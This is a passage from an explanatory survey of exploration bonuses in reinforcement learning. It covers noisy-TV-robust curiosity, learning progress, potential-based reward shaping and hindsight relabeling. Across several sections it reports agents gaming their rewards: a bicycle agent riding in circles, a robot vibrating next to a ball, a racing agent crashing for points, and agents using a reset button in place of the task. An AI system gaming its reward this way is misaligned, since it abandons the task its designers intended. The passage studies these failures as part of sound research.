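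The method's final error on the learnable half was 1.86, compared with 1.74 for an agent that knew the true noise levels, 2.35 for random exploration, and 7.11 for an agent rewarded for plain prediction error. The margin over random exploration is smaller partly because a random walk does well in an empty 30-by-30 grid. The method has not yet been tested on anything as complicated as a video game.

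If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the bonus stays high, so the agent keeps returning and collects the data needed to correct the estimate. Overestimating the noise on a learnable transition is harder to fix, because the low bonus gives the agent little reason to go back and collect that data.

### Explaining an outcome after the fact

Jarrett and colleagues begin with an example in which someone bets that a hidden die shows six, and loses. The bettor couldn't have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed one to five, and the loss then follows from the rules. Someone who didn't know the rules would still be puzzled after learning the roll. So the useful measure is how well the agent can explain an outcome once it knows the part that was luck.

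Their method has three steps. A generator network first looks at the observation x, the action a and the next observation x′, and produces a list of numbers z to stand for the luck. A second network f then reconstructs x′ from x, a and z. The bonus, averaged over possible outcomes, is

r_i = (1/λ) · ‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖² + dependence of z on (x, a)

Without the second term, the generator could copy x′ into z. Reconstruction would then be perfect even in places the agent had not learned to predict, so the agent would have no incentive to explore. The second term penalizes this copying by measuring the dependence (a form of mutual information) between z and the pair x and a, since z should not contain anything the agent could have predicted from them.

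Jarrett and colleagues prove that if λ is small enough, the bonus is at least as large as the divergence between the real environment and the agent's model. The bonus also falls to zero when the networks are as good as possible, provided they can represent the truth. The agent therefore has a reason to visit anything it has mislearned and no lasting reason to watch noise. In practice, a third network estimates the dependence term. By the paper's second theorem, this estimate is never too high and becomes exact only with unlimited samples, so the guarantee is approximate in any real run.

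The researchers added the method to BYOL-Explore, an existing curiosity algorithm that predicts learned embeddings of future observations. In the maze where doing nothing brought up random pixels, BYOL-Explore got stuck immediately and kept choosing to do nothing. The new version, BYOL-Hindsight, explored as well as it did without noise.

The more demanding test was Montezuma's Revenge with "sticky actions", a standard way to add randomness in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With curiosity as the only reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while BYOL-Hindsight found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well, so the protection against noise did not reduce performance there. Each of these results comes from three runs. Across the ten hardest Atari games for exploration, BYOL-Hindsight usually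 did better, but that comparison used one run per game.

BYOL-Hindsight also scored far higher than BYOL-Explore in Bank Heist. That result is harder to interpret because correcting for noise lowered the score in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' test of the same game. The number of rooms visited in Montezuma's Revenge measures exploration more directly.

### Rewarding the fall in error

Learning progress rewards the agent only for improving its predictions and does not require a model of the noise. On the eight-channel TV, the squared error is 7/8 both before and after the model updates, so the reward is zero. But improvement is hard to measure. *Curiosity-Critic* tested the simplest method, which compares the error on a transition just before and just after training on it. This method ended with an error of 2.94, worse than random exploration. The paper attributes this to relying on a single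 noisy sample each time.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* compares the current error with an average instead. Its method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), uses two networks. The *dynamics model* predicts the next observation, and ε stands for the logarithm of its mean squared error. The *error model* g predicts what ε would have been before the dynamics model's last update. The bonus is the difference:

r_i = g(x, a) − ε

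At every step, the agent stores the transition in one memory and the dynamics model's error in a short queue. After a set number of steps, the dynamics model trains on the stored transitions and the error model trains on the queue. The errors in the queue come from the older dynamics model, so the error model learns that model's average error.

The logarithm makes the reward depend on proportional improvement, so an agent gets as much reward when its error falls from 0.002 to 0.001 as when it falls from 0.8 to 0.4. It could therefore get a lot of reward by improving predictions that were already accurate enough for any practical purpose.

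Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus r_i is at least the information gain divided by a positive constant c. They also show that the bonus is zero when the information gain is zero, and that the converse holds under an extra condition. The proof assumes independent Gaussian noise and a model whose fit to the data depends only on its mean squared error. When the model also fits the size of the noise, c is half the number of data points, so the bound weakens as data accumulate.

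The paper calls the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, a stronger claim than the inequality supports. A large information gain guarantees a bonus of a certain size, but a large bonus can still come with a small information gain. The theorem rules out an excessive bonus only where there is nothing to learn.

### How well Learning Progress Monitoring works

Hou and colleagues first compared LPM with other methods on Mavor-Parker and colleagues' predictable and random pairs of handwritten digits. LPM's rewards for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 training steps. AMA's took about 400, and for part of that time they would have drawn an agent to noise. Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance (EDT), which rewards observations far from everything the agent remembers in the current episode, gave larger rewards to the random pairs throughout.

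The second test was a three-room 3D maze in the MiniWorld simulator, with 2,176 states and no task reward. The researchers ran it under three conditions: without noise, with a wall of random pixels in the middle room, and with an idle action that brought up random photographs. LPM visited an average of 1,347.6 states across the three conditions, 7.6% more than the next best method.

The paper's text describes LPM's coverage as the highest in every condition, but according to the results caption, EDT visited the most states without noise, at 1,276.1. The caption lists 1,434.0 states for LPM with the noisy wall and 1,340.0 with the photographs. For LPM to average 1,347.6 across the three conditions, it must have visited about 1,268.8 states without noise. That is roughly seven fewer than EDT, practically a tie, so LPM's advantage comes entirely from the noisy conditions.

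The drawback of robustness is easier to see in Mountain Car. The table gives the share of the 100 cells that each method visited, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
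| Inverse dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Noise reduced LPM's coverage the least, but without noise LPM covered about 15 percentage points less than the ensemble. With noise, LPM covered 6 points more than the ensemble, but its standard deviation between runs was 14.6 points, so five runs are too few to tell which is better. AMA did badly even without noise, which suggests that a method's ranking depends heavily on the environment and perhaps on who tunes it.

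The Atari tests included the task reward. Hou and colleagues gave each game two extra idle actions, and in the noisy version these replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM came first in four of six comparisons. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and left it almost unchanged in Ms. Pac-Man. Another novelty bonus, which did best in the ordinary version of Space Invaders, lost its entire score in the noisy one. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least twice as many. LPM's bonus faded as the agent got used to the rooms and jumped when it entered a new area. LPM uses only one extra network, so it needs much less computation than an ensemble.

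### Measuring learning without retraining

LPM still has to retrain its networks to measure their improvement. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether a sequence model could make this retraining unnecessary. Sequence models, such as language models, adapt their predictions to the history they are given without changing their weights, an ability known as *in-context learning*.

It has been proved that no reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions exactly matches information gain in every environment. Classic learning progress has a further problem, because it depends on how well the updated model would predict the observation it has just learned from, and a sequence model generally offers no way to calculate that.

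The best substitute they found hides the current observation from the model and measures how much worse the model predicts everything that follows. White noise produces no reward under this rule, because a random picture doesn't help to predict later ones. But some random events do help to predict later observations. Suppose a device moves the agent to a random room. After the first few uses, the agent learns nothing more about how the device works, yet knowing which room it landed in always helps to predict what it will see next. The reward never runs out, so an agent could get stuck using the device.

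This bias disappears when an action's effect does not depend on the current state, for instance when the agent chooses which of several independent experiments to run. In that case, the reward approaches information gain as the sequence gets longer.

### Where learning progress goes wrong

A reward for learning can favour the number of lessons over what the agent learns. Viteri and colleagues imagine sixteen equally likely worlds, which amounts to four unknown bits. One option reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them, one at a time, and never reveals the fourth. Suppose that the agent earns the total change in its probabilities at each step:

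r_i = Σ |new probability − old probability|

If the agent learns all four bits at once, the probability of the true world rises by 15/16 and the others fall by 15/16 in total, so it earns 1.875. On the slower route, it learns three bits one at a time. Each bit rules out half of the remaining worlds and earns 1, for a total of 3. The agent therefore earns more on the slower route, even though it learns one fewer bit. Information gain ranks the two options correctly, with 4 bits for the first and 3 for the second.

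The reward fails because it counts every change as positive. LPM subtracts one error score from another, so a drop in error from 0.8 to 0.1 should yield about the same total reward whether it takes one step or ten.

Forgetting could create a similar problem even for LPM. Suppose an agent learns to predict room A, then spends so long in room B that its network forgets what it learned about A. When the agent returns, its error in A can fall a second time, earning it reward again. A penalty for the earlier rise in error would cancel this reward, but the error rose while the agent was in room B, where its error in A wasn't measured.

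LPM has some protection against this. The dynamics model trains on stored transitions, which slows the forgetting. If g still predicts a low error for room A, the agent's first steps back in the room earn a negative reward, which offsets what it earns by relearning. But g trains only on a short queue, which held 100 errors in the maze and 128 in the Atari games, so g may forget too, and the agent could then collect the same reward repeatedly.

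*Curiosity-Critic* raises a related concern, that progress rewards based only on the current transition give the agent no reason to keep its older predictions accurate. An agent could plausibly forget what it had learned and then be rewarded for relearning it. Neither the paper's experiment nor Hou and colleagues' tests tracked whether this happened.

People seem to use something like learning progress. Hou and colleagues took their idea from *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021). By their account, that paper found that people track their own improvement as they explore and tend to choose whatever teaches them most. This makes learning progress a more credible way to avoid unlearnable activities, but it doesn't show that the activities people choose are useful for anything else.

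In *Curiosity-Critic*'s grid, the learnable squares showed meaningless, fixed patterns of 200 black or white pixels. The agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps among them, compared with 43% for random exploration. This counted as a success because the researchers wanted an accurate model of the grid. But the bonus for learning the patterns would have been just as large if the agent had also had a job to do in the noisy half.

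## When an exploration bonus displaces the task

An exploration bonus that does not reward noise can still lead an agent to neglect its task if the bonus lasts long enough to outweigh a reward that comes only once.

### What a lasting bonus is worth

Suppose that γ = 0.99 and that an agent can earn a bonus of 0.02 at every step, already multiplied by β, for as long as it stays in one part of its environment. The task pays 1, but the agent has to walk 50 steps to reach it. There is no bonus along the way, and the episode ends on arrival. The two options are worth:

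staying: 0.02 + 0.99·0.02 + 0.99²·0.02 + … = 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2

going: 0.99⁵⁰ · 1 ≈ 0.61

The best policy is to stay, even though the task reward is 50 times a single bonus. The two options are equally good when the bonus is 0.61 × 0.01, or about 0.006 per step.

This break-even point falls with distance, from about 0.009 when the task reward is 10 steps away to about 0.0013 when it is 200 steps away. Designers add bonuses mainly where task rewards are distant and hard to find, which is also where the smallest bonus is enough to displace the task.

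The sum leaves out several things, including repeated trips and time limits. If the agent went back to the start after each success and could repeat the trip forever, the trips would be worth about 1.5 in total, still less than the 2 it would get by staying. With a time limit, the agent could collect the bonus first and set off at the last possible moment, but another 50 steps of bonus would then be worth 0.79, so it would still do better to stay.

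The sum also assumes that the agent knows what both options are worth. A real agent may never have found the task reward, and it may need the bonus to explore far enough to find it. The sum's largest omission is that most bonuses shrink over time.

### What changes when the bonus fades

When an agent is 50 steps from the task reward, the reward's discounted value is 0.61, and each step of waiting lowers it by 1%, or about 0.006. If the exploration bonus shrinks with every step, the agent should leave once the next bonus is below 0.006. With a bonus of 0.02 ÷ n on the nth step, the first four bonuses are 0.02, 0.01, 0.0067 and 0.005, so the agent leaves after three steps. With 0.02 ÷ √n, a common formula for count-based bonuses, it leaves after ten. In both cases it reaches the task only slightly late.

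*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) studied exploration bonuses in small grid worlds. Agents given a count-based bonus learned many of the tasks with the least experience. The bonus also shrank quickly, at about the time the agent found the best policy, so it never dominated the task reward.

Fading doesn't always solve the problem, though. A bonus that has run out in one place may still be available in others, and a large environment can keep supplying new places throughout training. Some bonuses count visits only within the current episode, so they return to full size at the start of each episode.

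### Agents that followed the bonus

One of the best-known cases involves a reward for progress rather than curiosity. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for moving in the right direction. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) recount in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that the agent learned to ride in small circles, so it could collect the reward without limit and never reach the goal. They also mention a football-playing robot, described by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999, that learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate because its designers rewarded it for touching the ball.

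Riding in circles and vibrating are both exploitation, since neither is progress. In crowding out, the bonus works as designed, but the agent neglects the game. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* describes agents that placed themselves next to hazards in Montezuma's Revenge, which the paper calls "dancing with skulls". According to Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, such moments earned a high bonus because they were rare.

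Forbes and colleagues add that the agents became risk-seeking once they had used up the easy bonuses. Fading therefore made the behaviour worse in one respect, because as safe places became familiar, a larger share of the remaining bonuses came from dangerous ones.

A combined reward can also go wrong when the bonus works well by itself. *Motif* (2023) shows that adding the task reward to an intrinsic reward can cause an agent to lose its alignment with human intuition.

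### How three bonuses changed play in MiniGrid

Most comparisons of exploration bonuses measure only how much reward agents earn. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues cite as an example a 2020 study by Taiga and colleagues that ranked exploration methods on Atari games. Because a score can fail to show how much an agent wandered, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also recorded where agents spent their time.

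They used five maps from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent sees only a 7-by-7 patch of the map and receives one reward at the end, which is larger the sooner it finishes. Most of the maps were easy enough to learn without a bonus, because the researchers needed normal behaviour to compare with. They trained agents with three bonuses:

- *State count* pays 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state.
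- *Max entropy* pays the agent for keeping its choice of actions random.
- *ICM*, with its inverse dynamics features, pays for prediction error.

There were ten runs for every combination of bonus and map, and the researchers tuned β by hand for each.

On the smaller DoorKey map, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Without a bonus, it failed in two of the ten runs. Agents with any of the three bonuses reached the maximum reward sooner. On a larger map, no agent succeeded without a bonus, while agents with the state-count bonus succeeded in four of the ten runs.

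In FourRooms, by contrast, all three bonuses lowered the average reward. The agent and the goal start in random places in four connected rooms, and agents can learn the task without a bonus. Agents with the max entropy bonus or ICM spent much of early training in or near the first room, and Villalobos-Arias and colleagues think the bonus distracted them from looking for the goal.

*Policy divergence* measures how much a bonus changed behaviour by comparing the squares that agents visited with and without it. It adds up the differences in visits over all squares and divides by the number of steps. It is 0 if the visits match exactly and 2 if the agents have no square in common. For the three bonuses, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.99.

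The highest figure, for max entropy on RedBlueDoors, is hard to interpret. The agent must open two doors in order, and the tuned β was 0.000001. The entropy of a choice among six or seven actions is below 2, so the bonus added less than 0.000002 per step, yet the agents learned a poor policy that seemed to ignore the blue door. Either ordinary differences between training runs explain much of the divergence, or the training procedure magnified a negligible bonus, as happened in Wang's experiment with language-model agents.

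Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that bonuses helped in most of their settings and that the side effects may be less serious than the literature suggests. However, they tuned the bonus weight β, and the best value for ICM was 0.1 on the smaller DoorKey map but 0.000001 on RedBlueDoors, which is 100,000 times smaller. A designer who had to choose one weight in advance might see the bonus crowd out the task much more.

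### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to add a reward without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a score φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds this reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually pays, and moving back costs about as much. To see what an agent can earn this way, write φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and so on for the potentials of the states it passes through, and add up the discounted rewards:

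(γφ₁ − φ₀) + γ(γφ₂ − φ₁) + γ²(γφ₃ − φ₂) + … = γᴺφ_N − φ₀

The first step adds γφ₁ and the second subtracts it, the second adds γ²φ₂ and the third subtracts it, and so on. The sum *telescopes*, leaving only the first and last potentials after N steps. If the agent goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, γᴺφ_N shrinks to zero and the total is −φ₀. The agent can't choose where it starts, so every policy from that start earns the same total from shaping, and the added reward doesn't change which policy is best.

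Suppose a bicycle earns 1 for every metre it gets closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for riding away. If it rides in a circle 10 metres across, it earns 10 per lap. With potential-based shaping, where the potential is minus the distance to the goal and the discount factor γ is close to 1, the bicycle earns about 10 on one half of the lap and loses about 10 on the other, so it gains roughly nothing from the loop.

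The same argument applies to the agent that stayed for a bonus of 0.02. A designer can produce that bonus by giving the spot a potential of −2, since staying then earns 0.99 × (−2) − (−2) = 0.02 per step. If the agent never leaves, this adds up to a discounted total of 2. But if the goal has a potential of 0, walking there earns a discounted total of 0 − (−2) = 2 from shaping, plus 0.61 from the task. That makes 2.61, more than the 2 from staying, so the bonus no longer keeps the agent from going to the goal.

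When episodes end after a fixed time, the leftover term γᴺφ_N depends on the agent's final state, so an agent could get more reward by finishing in a state with high potential. In 2017, Grześ solved this by setting the potential to zero at the last step.

### Making the agent pay back its bonus

A curiosity bonus depends on the agent's history as well as its current state, so it doesn't fit the formula directly. The same square may earn a large bonus on the first visit and almost none on the hundredth.

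*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts such bonuses with a method called Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, when PBIM subtracts everything the agent has collected, adjusted for discounting, so that the discounted total is exactly zero. For example, if an agent collects 0.02 on each of 50 steps before the last one, PBIM then subtracts about 1.31. This is more than the 1.00 the agent received because a later subtraction counts for less.

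The proof requires each bonus to depend only on what the agent has done so far, not on its future actions. Prediction error and visit counts satisfy this, but *empowerment*, which rewards an agent for being able to influence what happens next, generally does not.

PBIM eventually deducts every bonus it gives, but it still works because a learning agent responds to the bonus immediately and learns about the deduction only gradually. By the time it has learned about the deduction, it may have found the task reward. Forbes and colleagues consider this delay an advantage.

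Because most exploration bonuses are positive, the delay also means that the agent gets small rewards throughout the episode and a large penalty at the end. It may at first learn that the places it reaches late are bad, when those are often the places it most needs to explore. A normalized version of PBIM reduces this effect by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus.

The later paper generalizes the method to Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which lets the designer choose when repayment happens. At time t, the agent receives

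F′_t = F_t − Σ γ^(i−t) · F_i · m(t, i)

F_i is the bonus earned at an earlier or current step i, and m(t, i) is the share of it that GRM subtracts at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and GRM can't subtract any of a bonus before the agent earns it. If GRM subtracts each bonus in full at the step where the agent earns it, the bonus disappears. If it subtracts every bonus on the last step, GRM becomes PBIM. Forbes and colleagues prove that every GRM reward leaves the best policies unchanged, and that GRM can reproduce any potential-based reward that also leaves them unchanged.

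### What repayment did in DoorKey

Forbes and colleagues tested these methods on the smaller DoorKey map with a bonus of α/n for the nth visit to a square in the same episode. They counted visits with and without the key separately. The task reward was 1 however long the agent took, so only discounting gave it a reason to finish sooner.

An agent gains by delaying when the exploration bonus for staying on a square exceeds the reward it loses by waiting. Just before the goal, waiting one step loses 1 − γ. In the weakest setting, with α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and a second visit to a square adds only 0.0025, so waiting there is never worthwhile. In the strongest, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the loss is 0.005 and a second visit adds 0.0125, so the agent gains by staying on a square until about its fourth visit.

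The table shows the average episode length after training and, for the strong setting, how long agents took to succeed reliably. PBIM and GRM are the normalized versions.

| Method | Steps per episode, weak setting | Steps per episode, strong setting | Training steps needed, strong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 634.8 | Did not succeed |
| Ordinary bonus | 37.3 | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
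| PBIM | 36.4 | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| GRM, repayment after 10 steps | 36.8 | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| GRM, repayment after 1 step | 36.9 | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

In the strong setting, the agent could not learn the task without the bonus, but the ordinary bonus also made it slow. GRM with a ten-step delay still let the agent learn the task and removed most of the extra steps. PBIM has the same guarantee as GRM, yet its agents still took 51 steps. They had evidently not reached the best policy after 10 million training steps, so the guarantee did not yet apply. PBIM without normalization failed completely.

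In the weak setting, the agent took slightly longer to learn the task with PBIM (1.67 million steps) than with the ordinary bonus (1.46 million). Forbes and colleagues suggest that the agent learned about the repayment too early and stopped following the bonus before it had mastered the task.

The researchers also tested a small world where the agent walks along the edge of a cliff and doesn't need a bonus. An agent without one found the shortest route in about 500 episodes. An agent with RND took about 4,000 to earn similar rewards, and in the earlier paper's version of the experiment it never reached the goal. The researchers call this a textbook example of the noisy TV problem, but their cliff had no random element, so crowding out is a better description. They deliberately kept RND's learning rate low to prevent the bonus from fading to zero, so the result is better evidence of what a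 lasting bonus can do than of how RND behaves with ordinary settings.

### Scoring the agent's knowledge

In *BAMDP SHAPING*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) instead use a potential that depends on what the agent knows as well as where it is. They treat learning itself as a decision problem, called a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process* (BAMDP). Its state combines the agent's current situation s with its history h, which is everything the agent has observed so far. Like the ideal learner behind information gain, the agent updates its beliefs as the history grows.

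One example shows why exploration bonuses are useful. A caterpillar sits on a weed that provides 21 units of food per step. Moving to a nearby bush uses up 5 units. There is a 10% chance that the bush provides 150 units per step, and otherwise it provides nothing. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420, while moving to the bush and staying there even if it is empty is worth only 280. But if the caterpillar can return to the weed when the bush is empty, the expected value of moving is 600. Many reinforcement learning algorithms choose actions as if they would learn nothing more, so they overlook the value of being able to return. An exploration bonus can compensate for this mistake.

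The paper splits the value of being in situation s with history h into two parts:

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

Here h₀ is the history at the start, before the agent has learned anything. The bracketed term is the *value of information*, which is how much more an ideal learner can expect to earn from s because of what it now knows. The last term is the *value of opportunity*, which is what s would be worth to a learner with only its initial beliefs. Exploring an empty part of a maze has value as information because it leaves a smaller area to search, while standing one step from a known goal has value as an opportunity.

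On this account, a bonus fails when it tracks neither part well. A bonus based on prediction error fails in front of a noisy TV, and even one based on information gain can fail if much of what the agent could learn is irrelevant to the task.

### Two theorems about knowledge-based potentials

The paper's potential-based reward compares the agent's history now with its history one step earlier:

F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

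The first theorem concerns *meta-learning*, in which an outer system searches for a good learning algorithm. The best algorithm is the one that gives the agent the highest return over its whole learning life, averaged over the environments it might face. If the added reward has this form, the algorithm that is best with it is also best without it. No other form of added reward can guarantee this for every problem.

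Lidayan and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that had ten pulls to divide between two levers, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. An untrained agent tends to switch levers too often, so the researchers added a bonus for returning to whichever lever had paid out first. Used as a potential, the bonus sped up learning and still led to the best strategy. But when it was added as an ordinary reward, the agent learned to keep pulling the first lever that paid, even when that was the 10% lever.

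The second theorem covers ordinary reinforcement learning, where training tries to find the best policy for a single episode. Telescoping leaves a term for what the agent knows at the end of the episode, so a policy that learns more can earn a little extra reward. The theorem therefore also requires that the potential never fall during training and that it have an upper limit. Under these conditions, the potential can't keep rising by a noticeable amount. For any margin ε > 0, after some point in training, the policy that maximizes the combined reward is within ε of the best achievable task return.

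The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. If an episode ends early, the agent has to receive the rest of its shaping reward at that point. The theorem does not specify how long the wait will be.

An experiment with 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, illustrates the limit. If the potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, it can never exceed 100. An agent given this bonus tried more levers than it would have without it, then settled on the rewarding one. Another agent, given a bonus for varying its last ten pulls, kept leaving the rewarding lever to collect that bonus.

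### Mountain Car

The paper's larger experiment used Mountain Car, where the car is too weak to drive straight up to the goal and must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The task reward is −1 per step, and an episode ends when the car reaches the goal or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues tried three ways of encouraging the car to climb, with ten runs of each.

The first bonus rewarded *displacement*, the car's horizontal distance from the bottom of the valley. Early in training this helped the car get further up the slopes, but the agent eventually learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it would have stopped the bonus. The researchers multiplied displacement by 4, so the bonus was larger than the penalty of 1 per step whenever the car was more than 0.25 from the bottom. They note that the outcome depends on this multiplier.

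The second method used current displacement as a potential. This removed the incentive to avoid the goal, but it didn't help the agent learn. Lidayan and colleagues suspect that the car lost its reward each time it rolled back, and rolling back is part of the solution.

The third agent used its greatest displacement so far as the potential, smoothed so that one lucky swing didn't count in full. Rolling back was no longer penalized, and a swing that only matched the record raised the potential very little. The record can't fall, and the width of the valley limits it, so the second theorem applies. This agent learned to reach the goal sooner than one without a bonus, and it did not learn to avoid the goal.

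The experiment relied on the researchers knowing that height matters to the task in either direction. To convert a general curiosity bonus, they propose splitting it into two potentials. One measures how unfamiliar the current state looks to a fixed model. The other is the best accuracy that the agent's predictive model has reached on a fixed set of examples. In a test with eight states, the ordinary curiosity bonus led the agent to watch a noisy TV, while the converted bonus helped it find the task reward.

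### Should the bonus survive the end of an episode?

Lidayan and colleagues object to PBIM cancelling the whole bonus at the end of each episode. They argue that what an agent has observed is still useful after the episode ends, so a potential that measures the value of information should not drop back to its starting point.

Forbes and colleagues cancel the bonus to get a stronger guarantee. Their method, PBIM, leaves the best policies exactly unchanged throughout training and lets the bonus rise or fall in any way. Lidayan and colleagues' method provides an approximate guarantee that takes effect only after some unknown time and requires a potential that never falls.

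The disagreement is partly about what the bonus is for. Under PBIM, an agent that could foresee the bonus being subtracted later would have no reason to explore beyond the task reward, so the method relies on the agent being short-sighted. A potential based on lasting knowledge gives even a far-sighted agent a reason to explore, because its gain in knowledge still counts when the episode ends.

How much is lost by cancelling a bonus therefore depends largely on what the bonus measures. The DoorKey bonus counted visits within a single episode, so it recorded nothing lasting, and cancelling it lost little. A record of every room an agent has ever visited persists across episodes, so cancelling a bonus based on it could lose more. Neither side tested its method directly against the other's, so the evidence doesn't show which is better when both are available.

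### Adjusting the weight instead

A designer can also keep the same bonus and change its weight, β. In the worked example, any weight that brings the bonus below 0.006 per step solves the problem. But the right weight depends on how far away the task reward is, and a weight low enough to prevent the problem may be too low to get the agent exploring.

Chen, Hong, Pajarinen and Agrawal automated the choice of how much weight to give the exploration bonus in *Redeeming intrinsic rewards via constrained optimization* (2022). Constrained optimization maximizes one quantity while requiring another to meet some condition, in this case that the bonus must not reduce the agent's task reward. Their algorithm, EIPO, raises the weight of the bonus when the agent needs to explore and lowers it when exploration is less useful. Another method, PIES, steadily reduces the weight to zero. Only the task reward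 remains by the end, but the agent spends part of its training without a bonus to help it explore.

Forbes and colleagues argue that tuning the bonus's weight doesn't in general guarantee that the best policy stays the same, and that EIPO needs extra networks, settings and optimization steps. PBIM and GRM add almost no computation. However, EIPO responds to how training is going, while GRM subtracts earlier bonuses on a schedule fixed in advance. In DoorKey, it made a large difference whether GRM subtracted them after one step, after ten steps or at the end of the episode.

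### The limits of optimality guarantees

A guarantee about the best policy applies to an agent only if it finds that policy. In their MiniGrid study, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues combined each of the three bonuses with GRM, which in theory should have removed the bonus's effect on the finished policy. In FourRooms, GRM brought the agents with max entropy and ICM closer to normal behaviour. But on an empty map, it raised the divergence for state count from 0.42 to 0.79. On RedBlueDoors, agents with state count alone learned the task in all ten runs, but adding GRM reduced this to seven. The researchers point out that there may not be enough time or computing power to reach the policy the theory describes.

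In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) found a much larger gap between the best policy and what an agent learned. The agents had three artificial needs that grew over time: to see something new, to pick up an object and to open a door. They earned reward whenever their needs fell. The reward telescopes, so an agent could earn at most 0.75 from it per episode, the amount it would get by removing all the needs it started with. Metoyer then added an action that reset every need to zero.

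On the DoorKey map, solving the task was still the best policy. On each of 200 sampled layouts, some route to the goal earned a combined return of at least 1.46, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for any policy that failed. Yet agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs when they had the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 when they didn't. On a second map, they solved it in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it.

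The agents still chose actions almost at random, and in two of the four settings they pressed the button less often than chance, so they had not become skilled at pressing it. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about 15% of episodes. A plausible explanation is that the reset removed the needs whose relief would have guided them through the door. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3.

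Metoyer's reward leaves out the discount factor γ and depends slightly on how the episode ends, so it is not a strict test of potential-based shaping. But it shows that capping the bonus and proving that it preserves the best policy are not enough to keep the bonus from displacing the task while an agent is still learning.

The training procedure can also violate the assumptions behind a proof. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when guarantees still hold under three common features of modern systems: replaying stored experience, learning from the agent's own estimates of future reward, and rescaling rewards. Replay, for instance, can mix bonuses the agent earned under an old potential with bonuses from the current one, so that the terms no longer cancel exactly.

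Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the reward the designer wrote down. Lidayan and colleagues cite a racing game in which an agent learned to crash repeatedly because that earned the most points, although the goal was to finish first. If the points are the written reward, a potential-based bonus leaves crashing as the best policy. The bonus may even help the agent find that policy sooner, because it helps the agent explore.

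## Hindsight relabeling and the credit it gives to luck

Hindsight relabeling counts a failed attempt as a success at a different goal. This gives an agent successes to learn from before it can do its task at all, without adding a bonus to the reward. But the attempt may have reached the new goal by luck, and the new goal may be one that nobody wants.

### One policy for many goals

An agent that learns this way has a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes the goal as an input, and usually also trains a value function, Q(s, a, g). The value function estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then pursuing goal g as well as the agent can. The designer supplies a rule for checking whether a state satisfies a goal, and a way to find a goal that any given state satisfies. Both are easy for a robot that moves a box, because the goal is a position for the box, and every state satisfies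 the goal of having the box where it is now.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy problem to show why such an agent needs help. The agent has a row of switches and flips one per step until they match a target pattern. Every step before that earns −1. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so an untrained agent practically never earns anything else. Rewarding novelty doesn't solve this, because the agent already sees plenty of new patterns and there are too many to explore. A standard algorithm solved the problem with up to 13 switches on its own and up to 50 with hindsight relabeling.

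### Turning a failed attempt into a success

Take the earlier example of an agent that sets out for room nine of the maze and ends up in room four. Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) handles the attempt in four steps:

1. It stores every move of the attempt, with the state, the action, the next state, the goal (room nine) and the reward (−1 each time).
2. It copies the moves and replaces the goal with one that the attempt reached, here room four.
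3. It recomputes the reward for each copy, using the designer's own rule. The move into room four now earns 0 instead of −1.
4. It trains on a random mix of originals and copies. For each one, it nudges Q(s, a, g) towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′, g), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

The fourth step requires an *off-policy* algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions the agent chose for some other reason. Such an algorithm can reuse the attempt because the maze doesn't respond to the agent's goal. A door leads to the same room whichever room the agent wanted. (Jarrett and colleagues' curiosity method also works in hindsight, but it reconstructs the luck behind an outcome and leaves the goal alone.)

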